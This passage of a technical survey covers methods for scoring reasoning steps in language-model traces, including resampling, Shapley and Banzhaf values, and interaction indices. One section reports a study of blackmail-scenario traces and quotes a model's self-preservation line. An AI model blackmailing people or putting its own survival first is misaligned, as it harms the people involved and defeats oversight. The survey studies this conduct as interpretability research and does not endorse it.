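| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
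| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but changed their plans only slightly more often in response to them. In mathematics, models ignored resampled sentences most often and changed their plans most often in response to handwritten ones. Resampled sentences still had the largest average effect on a separate scale from 0 to 5 (3.84 against about 3.5). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Most work on scoring steps uses mathematics problems, so their main result may not apply to it.

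A model continues from the text alone, so a given sentence in a given place has the same effect whoever wrote it. Any difference between handwritten and resampled insertions must lie in the sentences themselves. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", whereas one resampled insertion, "However, that's speculative", responds to the specific claim before it. The experiment therefore seems to be better evidence that generic remarks have little effect than that artificial text has little effect. It tested only insertions, but the warning plausibly extends to baselines that remove or alter a step, because those traces are also off-policy.

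### When the content comes back

Content that resampling removes often returns a few sentences later, as in the pencil problem. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency and call it resilience. The procedure is as follows:

1. Resample the trace from the target sentence onward.
2. Find the new sentence whose embedding is most similar to the target's.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold (the median in their data), move to that sentence and resample from there.
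4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, and count the rounds.

In all four models, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", lasted the fewest rounds of any kind, only about one to four, while plans were harder to remove.

The researchers then redefined importance, because a removed sentence's content could reappear later in the trace and hide the effect of removing it. Ordinary counterfactual importance requires only that the substitute sentence differ from the original. The new measure, counterfactual++ importance, keeps a rollout only if no sentence from the substitute to the end of the trace resembles the original. It then compares the final answers with those from rollouts that contain the original sentence, again by KL divergence.

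All kinds of sentences in the blackmail traces scored similarly on the ordinary measure. On the new one, plans scored clearly higher, and sentences about self-preservation scored almost zero, about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail, but they don't treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part inside the model.

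The high score for plans may partly reflect how the traces were filtered. If no sentence in a trace resembles a plan to threaten Kyle, the model has probably decided to do something else, so the filter selects traces that are already unlikely to end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, because a model can easily blackmail someone without first writing that it wants to survive.

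The same selection would affect a mathematics trace. Rollouts of the pencil problem that never compute 14 × 12 are mostly those where the model found another method or made a mistake. Sentences that differ only in a number also tend to have similar embeddings, so depending on the similarity threshold, a rollout that says the school has 186 pencils could count as still containing the step with 168.

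### The older debate about absent features

Researchers who explain predictions from tables and images have argued for years about what it means for a feature to be absent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-value methods, and distinguish three versions of it. Let f be the model, x its input, and S the set of features we keep.

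- Single reference: fill in the absent features from one fixed input, such as all zeros.
- Interventional: fill them in from many reference inputs, without regard to the features we kept, and average f over the results.
- Conditional: average f over realistic inputs that share the features we kept.

Deleting a step or replacing it with a blank is a single-reference method. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) handles absence in two ways. It leaves out absent puzzle sentences but gives absent blocks values from 100 background questions, which makes the scores interventional. Sarpong and Commey note that the interventional and conditional versions agree only if the features are independent. Reasoning steps are far from independent because the model writes each one after reading those before it.

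Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued for the interventional version in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2020). They reasoned that we want to know how the output responds when we change the input, and that correlations among the features in the data have no bearing on that. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020), Sundararajan and Najmi showed that the conditional version can credit a feature the model never uses, just because it is correlated with one the model does use. They preferred a single reference.

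Suppose that in the pencil trace, the model takes the number of pencils given out only from step 3 and never uses step 2. We keep steps 1 and 2 and replace step 3. The conditional method picks a sentence that would usually follow step 2, so the replacement also contains 135. The model answers correctly, and step 2 gets credit even though the model never used it. The interventional method might instead take a sentence from an unrelated trace, such as "So 48 pencils go to the pupils". The model then answers 120, and step 2 correctly gets no credit, but the trace now contradicts itself, which few real traces do.

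Frye and colleagues made this objection in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2021). If we mix features that never occur together, the scores depend on how the model behaves where it has no data, which may tell us little about its normal behaviour. Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee took a middle position in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), arguing that interventional scores suit questions about the model and conditional scores suit questions about patterns in the data.

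Hase, Xie and Bansal extended the objection to removal in general in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). An input with missing parts is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response may partly reflect arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. They proposed including such inputs in training. This is a good solution for someone about to train a model, but it doesn't help an auditor explain an answer from a finished model, because retraining would produce a different one.

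Language models were probably trained on plenty of text that skips steps, so a short gap may do less harm than a blacked-out patch does in an image. This is less likely to hold when 70 of a trace's 144 sentences are missing, and computing Shapley values requires many coalitions that leave out about that much.

Resampling gives the conditional version only when the kept steps come first. If we keep step 1 and drop the rest, the model can continue from step 1. If we keep steps 1 and 3, the replacement for step 2 has to fit both of them, and a model that writes from left to right doesn't sample such a sentence directly. The experimenter can let the model rewrite everything after step 1, which loses the original step 3, or put step 3 back and risk a contradiction. Rollouts therefore need a further rule to give a value for every coalition.

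### What to score

The most common value functions are the log-probability of an answer, the result of a forced answer, and the share of rollouts that end in a particular way. The scale alone can create or remove an interaction. Suppose each of two steps makes the answer ten times as likely:

| Steps kept | Probability of the answer | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | −2 |
| step 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
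| step 2 | 0.1 | −1 |
| both | 1 | 0 |

When the score is a probability, a step adds 0.09 alone and 0.9 when the other step is present, which is strong synergy. When the score is the base-10 logarithm of that probability, the step adds 1 in both cases, so the two steps don't interact. A claim that two steps interact is therefore incomplete without the scale.

Log-probabilities take little compute, because the model only has to process the answer, not generate one. They are also sensitive to changes that don't matter. A drop in probability from one in a hundred to one in a million counts for more than a drop from 0.9 to 0.1, although only the second is likely to change the model's answer. Combining log-probabilities with correctness can cause another problem. Xin and colleagues multiply the average log-probability of the output by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Log-probabilities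 are never positive, so a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores less. An expression that turned a wrong answer into a right one would therefore get a negative contribution. Xin and colleagues also describe the quantity as an average of logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, which can be positive, so their code may not have this problem.

Fewer steps can be removed under a stricter measure. Chowdhury and Manocha's figure of 46% is based only on whether the model gives the same answer. The figure fell to 39% when the model's probabilities over the possible answers also had to stay close to the original ones, and to 34% with a tighter limit. Some steps that looked superfluous had been making the model more certain.

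*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) argues that forced answers undervalue groundwork, such as a segment that interprets the problem or rules out a wrong approach. The decision to convert to decimal in the base-16 trace was an example.

Outcome rates give such groundwork a chance to pay off. Du and colleagues define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. This is the rate of correct answers when the model continues from just after the step, minus the rate when it continues from just before. The second rate includes rollouts in which the model writes the same step again. If it does so with probability p, then

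advantage = (1 − p) × (success rate with the step − success rate with other steps).

The advantage measures how much better a step was than what the model would have written on average. If the model writes a step 90% of the time, and success is certain with the step and impossible without it, the advantage is only 0.1. Bogdan and colleagues filter out rollouts in which the substitute is similar to the original step, which comes closer to measuring the difference in success with and without the step.

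Researchers also have to choose which answer to track. Chowdhury and Manocha track the model's original answer, right or wrong, while Du and colleagues track the correct one. When a trace ends in a wrong answer, the step that caused the error can score high on the first measure and below zero on the second.

Any measure that involves sampling is also noisy. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that this noise can make the contributions add up to the wrong total. If we add step 1 and then step 2, their contributions are v({1}) − v(∅) and v({1, 2}) − v({1}), so v({1}) should cancel in their sum. If we sample v({1}) twice and get 0.6 and then 0.7, the sum is 0.1 too low. Storing and reusing each coalition's value restores the correct total, but a stored estimate can still be wrong.

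### Later steps that give the result away

Most deletion experiments keep the text after the deleted step, and that text often contains the step's result. Suppose the pencil trace had a fourth step, "168 − 135 = 33". Every coalition containing that step would have a value of 1, even the step alone. If only that step were deleted, the model would do the subtraction itself and still succeed. All four leave-one-out scores would therefore be 0, even though the model needs the trace to succeed.

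Later steps can leak a deleted step's result even without stating a final answer. Step 3 already reveals the result of step 2, and a fourth step containing only "168 − 135" would reveal both inputs. So a low deletion score may mean that the model never needed the step, or that the step's result can be recovered from later steps. Chowdhury and Manocha leave later steps in place, so their 46% includes an unknown number of steps whose results can be recovered this way. That number could be large, since the ending of a trace may reveal the answer by itself, as Zhai and colleagues found with QwQ-32B.

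Experimenters can close the leak by cutting the trace off after the step they are scoring, but then they can't see how later steps use it. They can have the model rewrite everything that follows, but the content may reappear. Or they can remove the sentences that state the result. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* does this with steps that gave the answer by themselves. This keeps most of the original trace, but someone has to decide which sentences state the result.

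### When the model can answer without the trace

The value of the empty coalition, v(∅), is rarely zero, because a language model given only the question still answers and is sometimes right. Naudot and colleagues therefore measure v(∅) and use it as the reference point instead of setting it to zero. They then divide v(N) − v(∅), the improvement from the trace, among the steps.

If a model answers correctly 90% of the time without a trace and 95% of the time with one, the steps share a gain of only 0.05, which noise can easily obscure. Scalena and colleagues exclude such cases by dropping a trace if the model already answers correctly from the question alone, or if the full trace raises its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The remaining scores are easier to interpret, but they describe only the questions on which reasoning helps a great deal.

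Low scores on an easy question show that the model could have answered without its trace, but they don't prove that it ignored the trace. It may still have copied the answer from the trace's last sentence, just as someone who knows a phone number may read it off a card.

The size of v(∅) also depends on the value function. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on school arithmetic from 2% to 96%. With forced answers, v(∅) is therefore about 0.02, and an average trace adds about 0.94. With rollouts, the model starts from the question and writes a new trace, so v(∅) is already about 0.96 and an average trace adds almost nothing. Both figures are correct, because the first measures what the model gains from having a trace to read and the second measures what it gains from having this particular trace rather than another it wrote itself.

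## Shapley values of reasoning steps

Once we have chosen the units, the baseline and the score, every coalition of steps has a value. The Shapley value turns these 2^n values into one number for each of the n steps. If we add the steps to an empty trace one at a time, we can credit each step with the resulting change in value. A step's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! orderings of the steps. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this average in 1953. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

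The pencil problem has three steps and therefore six orders. In each one, the value jumps from 0 to 1 at a single step.

| Order of arrival | Value after each arrival | Step that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Step 1 gets the credit in four of the six orders, and steps 2 and 3 get it in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, whereas the leave-one-out scores were 1, 0 and 0. Leave-one-out scoring counts only what a step contributes when it is added last, so it misses the two orders in which step 2 or step 3 completes the answer. Forced answers use only the top row.

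The orders are just a way of averaging. The kept steps stay in the sequence the model wrote them in, although one can still object that step 3 could never have come before step 2.

For longer traces it is easier to sum over coalitions than over orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all coalitions S that lack step i, |S| is the number of steps in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with step i added. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, the weight in front is the fraction of orders in which the steps in S, and no others, come before i. With three steps, the weight is 1/3 if S is empty or holds both other steps, and 1/6 if S holds one of them. For step 1 this gives

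1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.

Equivalently, one can average a step's marginal contributions within each coalition size and then average those results over the sizes. Each size counts equally, however many coalitions it has. In a trace of 144 steps, the effect of deleting a step from the full trace therefore has a weight of only 1/144 in that step's score.

### What the axioms mean for steps

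Shapley proved that only one scoring rule satisfies a short list of axioms, now usually given as efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity. Papers often cite this uniqueness result as the reason to use Shapley values. But the axioms were meant for dividing earnings, and some suit reasoning steps better than others.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gain from the whole trace. This makes sense for dividing a fixed amount, such as a reward during training, but less sense for an auditor who wants to know how much worse the answer would be without a given step. If the total gain is 1 and the answer needs both of two steps, removing either one loses the full gain, so the two losses add up to 2. *Feature Importance* (2023) makes the same objection for statistical models, where interactions give us reason to expect that importance will not add up. It also questions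 what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The size of a step's score depends heavily on the length of the trace. If 144 steps share a gain of 1, the average score is about 0.007, so a score of 0.05 is high there but would be low in a trace of three steps.

Under symmetry, two steps that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score. In the pencil problem, step 2 therefore can't score higher than step 3, even though step 3 only copies step 2's result. This is hard to object to if v is the only information we have.

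The null player axiom gives a score of zero to any step that never changes the value of any coalition. This is much stricter than requiring that deleting the step from the full trace has no effect. Deleting only step 2 leaves the value unchanged, but step 2 isn't a null player because adding it to {1} raises the value from 0 to 1. The axiom is reasonable for pure filler, but few steps will meet the condition exactly, since almost any added text shifts a log-probability a little. A step can also get credit from coalitions that reveal little about the real trace. Whether sentence 90 helps a trace that consists of sentences 3 and 61 has little to do with how the model used all 144 sentences, and *Feature Importance* questions whether a measure of importance should refer to every submodel.

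Additivity means that if we add two value functions, each step's Shapley values add up too. This is convenient when we score a trace by the mean log-probability of its answer tokens, because a step's Shapley value is then the mean of its Shapley values for the individual tokens. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls the additivity axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two", because the sum of two games usually has no particular meaning.

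The pencil problem shows how much the scores depend on this axiom. Its value function is the sum of three simpler ones, and the other axioms alone determine the scores for each of these. Steps that play no part get zero, and the rest are interchangeable, so they share the value equally.

| Part of the value function | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if steps 1 and 2 are present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
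| +1 if steps 1 and 3 are present | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −1 if all three are present | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **Sum** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

Any value function can be split up like this once we subtract v(∅), so only one rule satisfies the axioms. The −1 corrects for counting the answer twice when both routes to it are available. Step 1 is assigned a third of this correction, although only steps 2 and 3 duplicate each other. If those two steps were assigned all of it, the scores would be 1, 0 and 0, the same as the leave-one-out scores. Additivity rules this out because it requires us to divide up each part independently of the others.

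### Joint and redundant steps get the same score

Shapley values correct the totals that leave-one-out scoring gets wrong, but they don't show whether steps work together or replace each other. The three two-step problems below illustrate this.

| | Answer needs both | Either suffices | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with neither step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value with one step | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
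| Value with both steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Leave-one-out scores** | **1 and 1** | **0 and 0** | **1/2 and 1/2** |
| **Shapley values** | **1/2 and 1/2** | **1/2 and 1/2** | **1/2 and 1/2** |

When the answer needs both steps, the step added second gets all the credit, and when either step suffices, the one added first gets it. Each step comes first in one order and second in the other, so its average credit is 1/2 in both cases. Similarly, ten steps get 1/10 each whether the answer needs all of them or they are copies of one sufficient step.

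*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* counts the equal split among duplicates as an advantage, since leave-one-out scoring would give every duplicate zero. This is reasonable for training, where the aim is to reward every sampled solution that found a good approach, though each further copy also reduces the others' shares. But a score of 1/2 doesn't show what happens when a step is deleted, because the deletion could lose the answer, change nothing, or have an effect in between.

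This also matters for shortening a trace. If we delete every step of the pencil problem that scores below 0.2, we delete steps 2 and 3 together and lose the answer, as we would with leave-one-out scores. Deleting one step and then recomputing the scores would be safer. Without step 3, the answer needs both remaining steps, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, which is above the threshold.

Comparing leave-one-out scores with Shapley values helps somewhat in identifying interactions. With two steps, a step's leave-one-out score minus its Shapley value is half of v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. In the pencil problem, the differences for steps 1, 2 and 3 are 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. They correctly suggest that step 1 mostly works together with other steps and that steps 2 and 3 are mostly replaceable. But each difference is a net figure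 for one step, so the differences don't show that step 2 needs step 1 and duplicates step 3.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value uses the same marginal contributions as the Shapley value but gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2^(n−1). It was designed to measure voting power, and *Data Banzhaf* (2022) traces it to work by Lionel Penrose in 1946. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes it as the mean value of the coalitions that contain a step minus the mean value of those that don't.

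In the pencil problem, the coalitions with step 1 have a mean value of 3/4 and those without it have a mean of 0, so step 1 has a Banzhaf value of 3/4. Steps 2 and 3 have values of 1/4 each. The total is 5/4, which is more than the value of the full trace. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry and the null player axiom but not efficiency (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026, *Dimensions of Power*). The total can also be far too small. If an answer needs ten steps jointly, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and the ten values add up to only 2% of the gain.

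Changing the weights doesn't separate synergy from redundancy either, since the two steps score 1/2 each in all three problems in the table above. The coefficients of a linear equation fitted by least squares to all the coalitions are the Banzhaf values, which is why the earlier fits to two-step problems gave 0.5 for every step.

In long traces, the Banzhaf and Shapley values depend on quite different coalitions. With 144 steps, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions that keep between 60 and 83 of the other 143 steps. The Shapley value spreads its weight evenly over all coalition sizes, so it also includes nearly complete traces, which look more like text the model would normally read.

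The Banzhaf value is less sensitive to noise than the Shapley value. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives the maximum ratio of error in the scores to error in the coalition values. For ten steps, its formulas give about 0.06 for the Banzhaf value, 0.45 for the Shapley value and 3.3 for leave-one-out scores. These figures assume that all 1,024 coalitions have been measured, which is rarely possible for a real trace. The Shapley value is the most robust of the methods that average over the orders in which steps are added and therefore satisfy efficiency.

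### Repeated numbers in a trace

Leo Gao applied Shapley values to reasoning traces in a 2023 blog post, *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*. The post begins with a simpler experiment on GSM8K. Gao took traces that led to a correct answer, changed a random number in each by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model relied on the altered number, it should almost always have reached a wrong answer.

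| Model | Accuracy before the change | Still correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4 base model, two examples | 73% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 43% | 33% |

The last column covers only traces that were originally correct. GPT-4 recovered from most of the errors, and almost as often (65%) on problems it could solve only with a trace, so its recoveries were not simply due to being able to solve the problems without one. Gao suggests that the model may have treated the wrong number as a typo, or may have done some of the calculation without writing it down. A typo is easy to correct if the right number appears earlier or the calculation that produces it is still there.

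Gao used Shapley values to handle this kind of redundancy. If the model looks at three places where a number occurs and uses the majority value, changing one of them has little effect, even though the model uses all three. Shapley values give each place a third of the credit. Gao treated the individual numbers in the text as the players, an underscore in place of a number as the baseline, and the log-probability of a later number as the score. Gao then set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1 for each later number.

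In one example, the 3 in "23 − 20 = 3" depended heavily on the 23 and the 20 before it. Gao used entropy to measure how widely the credit was spread. Entropy is zero when one source gets all the credit and grows as more sources share it. On one sample of text, the mean entropy was 0.796 for text-davinci-001, 0.967 for GPT-3.5 and 1.133 for GPT-4. These values correspond to credit split equally among about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 sources, respectively.

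The higher entropy in stronger models could come from checking a number against more copies or from combining more information. When a model subtracts 20 from 23, the two numbers split the credit because it needs both, but two copies of 23 also split the credit when the model can read either one. If a strong model can predict a number well even when all the earlier ones are blanked out, the total credit is tiny, but rescaling makes that number count as much as any other. Noise in such cases could then make the credit look widely spread. The increase comes from a single sample of text, so it is only a reason to look further. Gao also warns that underscores are unusual input and that the scores need not match the flow of information inside the model.

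### Players outside the trace

Much related work assigns Shapley values to players other than the parts of a trace the model wrote. *Compositional RL* scores language models that work together. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores training examples and then the reasoning steps inside them, so an absent step is one that the model never trained on. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* scores the sentences of the problem. It found that irrelevant sentences got more credit if they mentioned the object in the question, a sign that the model partly relies on matching names. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) comes closer, estimating Shapley values for the steps of an AI agent's run.

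Xin and colleagues use stratified sampling to score the expressions in a prompt's worked examples without testing every coalition. For each expression and each coalition size, they sample up to m coalitions of that size and measure what the expression adds to each. They then average the results within each size and then across sizes. This takes at most 2mn² evaluations for n expressions. Their prompts with one worked example have at most seven expressions and so at most 128 coalitions, few enough to test them all. Sampling saves more evaluations in prompts with four examples, which have up to 16 expressions and 65,536 coalitions.

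Xin and colleagues then average each expression's Shapley value over several problems and count the signs. Their measure, CoSP (Cardinality of Shapley Positives), is the number of expressions with a positive average minus λ times the number without one. They use λ = 0 and λ = 1, and call the results CoSP-0 and CoSP-1. To test the measure, they calculated how strongly it correlates with accuracy across different worked examples. These are the averages over five benchmarks and three prompt lengths:

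| Measure compared with accuracy | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSP-0 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| CoSP-1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Sum of the Shapley values | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Number of expressions | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.10 |

CoSP-0 does best on average, but its individual correlations range from −0.63 to 0.82. On GSM8K with one worked example, counting the expressions does as well for both LLaMA models. The third row, for the sum of the Shapley values, is more informative. By efficiency, this sum equals what all the expressions together add to the value function, apart from sampling error. If it barely tracks accuracy, the value function, which can penalise correct answers as we saw, is probably a poor measure of how much the expressions help.

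A step can also score low because its result appears elsewhere in the text. In one example from Xin and colleagues, a problem about six strings, the expression "6/3 = 2" has a low score, and they call it irrelevant. The solution does use that 2, but the text right after the expression mentions "two strings", so the model doesn't need the expression.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, compared Shapley values directly with leave-one-out scores for written instructions to AI agents. The players are blocks of a skill file, a document that tells an agent how to carry out a task such as filling in an offer letter. An absent block is deleted from the file, and a coalition's value is the agent's success rate. They tested all 3,584 coalitions from three files with 9, 10 and 11 blocks, on three tasks each, so the Shapley values are exact for the measured success rates.

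They compared rankings by removing the top-ranked blocks one after another and plotting the mean success rate over all coalitions that contain none of the removed blocks. The curve fell fastest for Shapley values on all three files. But this test favours Shapley values, because the block whose removal lowers the mean most is always the one with the highest Banzhaf value, and Shapley values often produce a similar ranking. If the test had instead deleted the top block from the complete file, leave-one-out scoring would by definition have produced the largest first drop.

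Liu and colleagues also note that leave-one-out scores often tie. With three tasks, a success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a leave-one-out score has seven possible values, and at least two of the nine blocks must tie. Shapley values can separate tied blocks because they average over hundreds of coalitions, but some of the differences may be noise. The lowest-scoring block that Liu and colleagues show, a remark about why Word files split up text, has a value of −0.02.

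They found that the blocks' effects were largely additive, which makes this an easier case than a reasoning trace, where most steps build on earlier ones. They warn that in tightly coupled procedures, removing an intermediate step can make everything after it fail. A step may then have a high Shapley value only because the procedure can't run without it, not because it is especially useful.

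## Interaction indices: scoring groups of steps

Shapley values give each step only one number, so they can't distinguish steps that need each other from steps that can replace each other. Interaction indices also score pairs and larger groups. They all start from the same comparison of four coalitions.

### The effect of a pair

Take two steps i and j, and a coalition S that contains neither. The discrete derivative of the pair at S is

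v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

This is the marginal contribution of i when j is present, minus its marginal contribution when j is absent. For the three two-step problems that all had Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2, with S empty, it gives:

- the answer needs both steps: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1
- either step suffices: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1
- each step adds half: 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0

As with the pair term that AttriCoT's linear equation lacks, the sign is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy.

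When there are more than two steps, the result depends on which others are present. The pencil problem has two possible contexts for each pair:

| Pair | Third step absent | Third step present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −1 |

Steps 1 and 2 work together when step 3 is absent. Once step 3 supplies the figure of 135, step 2 adds nothing, so the interaction disappears. Steps 2 and 3 can replace each other only when step 1 is present, because neither helps without it. To give each pair a single score, we have to choose one context or average over several.

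The discrete derivative of three steps is the change in a pair's derivative when we add the third step. It is −1 here, whichever pair we start from.

### Möbius coefficients

We can also describe the whole value function as a sum of group effects. The Möbius coefficient of a group, which economists call its Harsanyi dividend, is the group's value minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it:

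a(S) = v(S) − Σ a(T), summed over every T that is contained in S but smaller than S.

For the pencil problem, we start with the empty coalition, whose coefficient is 0, and work upwards.

| Group | Value | Sum of smaller groups' coefficients | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} or {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 2 | −1 |

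These are the same three parts we used to explain the additivity axiom. If xᵢ is 1 when step i is kept and 0 when it is absent, the value function is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃. As before, dividing each part equally among its steps gives the Shapley values. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) states this rule for any value function.

The coefficients lose no information, but they are easy to misread. The pair {2, 3} has a coefficient of 0, even though step 3 just restates step 2. Their redundancy appears only in the coefficient of −1 for {1, 2, 3}, because the redundancy has no effect unless step 1 is present.

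Simple redundancy can also produce a very long list of coefficients. If a trace contains ten copies of one sufficient step, all 1,023 non-empty groups have nonzero coefficients, +1 for groups of odd size and −1 for groups of even size. Real outputs may be simpler. *SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (Butler and Agarwal, 2025) rely on the observation that a few interactions often account for most of a language model's output.

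Another weakness of small-group coefficients for reasoning traces is that they depend only on what the model does when it reads very few steps. In a trace of 144 steps, the coefficient of a pair depends only on what the model does when it reads at most two of them.

### Three indices for pairs

Interaction indices shorten the list by scoring only groups up to a chosen size, called the order. At order 2, they score pairs and usually single steps, so they need a rule for handling the effects of larger groups. Three indices use different rules.

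The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's discrete derivative over contexts. We treat the pair as a single player, add the players in a random order, and calculate the derivative at the point where the pair arrives. Guillermo Owen proposed this index for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. For a pair in a trace of n steps, the weight of context S is

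|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!.

In the pencil problem, the third step is equally likely to arrive before or after the pair, so each context has a weight of 1/2. The pair of steps 1 and 2 scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, as does the pair of steps 1 and 3. The pair of steps 2 and 3 scores −1/2.

The Shapley-Taylor index (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*) keeps the two steps as separate players. The context is the set of steps that come before both of them in an order. The third step comes first in a third of the orders, so the weights are 2/3 without it and 1/3 with it. The three pairs therefore score 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. At order 2, a single step's score is v({i}) − v(∅), which is 0 for all three steps.

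The name comes from the Taylor series. If we keep each step of the pencil problem independently with probability t, the expected value is 2t² − t³. A Taylor series describes this curve by its derivatives at t = 0, where the trace is empty, plus a remainder. The index likewise measures single steps at the empty trace and assigns the remainder to pairs.

Faith-Shap, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treats the scores as a prediction of the value function. To predict the value of a coalition, we add v(∅) and the scores of all the single steps and pairs inside it. The scores are those that minimise the weighted squared error over all coalitions, provided that the predictions for the empty and full traces are exact. The weight of a coalition with s of the n steps is proportional to

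(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With only single-step scores, the same fit gives the Shapley values. For the pencil problem, Faith-Shap gives 1/6 to each single step, 1/2 to each pair that contains step 1, and −1/2 to steps 2 and 3.

| Scored unit | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
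| step 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| step 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| steps 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| steps 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| steps 2 and 3 | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| **Sum** | **3/2** | **1** | **1** |

For single steps, the Shapley interaction index is the ordinary Shapley value. The three steps' values already add up to 1 without the pair scores.

### What each index gives up

All three indices satisfy versions of the additivity, symmetry and null player axioms. For groups, the null player axiom means that a step with no effect on any coalition doesn't interact with any other step. Efficiency requires the scores of all single steps and pairs to add up to v(N) − v(∅). These four axioms no longer determine a unique rule once we score pairs, so each index needs a further requirement.

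| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity, symmetry, null player | yes | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | no | yes | yes |
| Further requirement | recursion | interaction distribution | best fit |

Recursion defines the score of a pair of steps as the Shapley value of one step when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. If step 3 is always present, step 2 contributes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0. If step 3 is always absent, the answer needs both step 1 and step 2, so step 2 has a Shapley value of 1/2. The score for steps 2 and 3 is therefore 0 − 1/2 = −1/2.

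Interaction distribution applies when a group of steps has an effect only if all its members are present. At order 2, where pairs are the largest groups scored, single steps get no credit for such an effect, even if they belong to the group. If the group has more than two steps, pairs get the credit.

Tsai and colleagues regard both requirements as less natural than the original axioms, since their main purpose is to leave only one possible index. They argue that it is better to ask for scores that predict the value function well. We can check this for the pencil problem by adding up the scores inside each coalition:

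| Coalition | True value | Shapley values only | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| {2} | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| {3} | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
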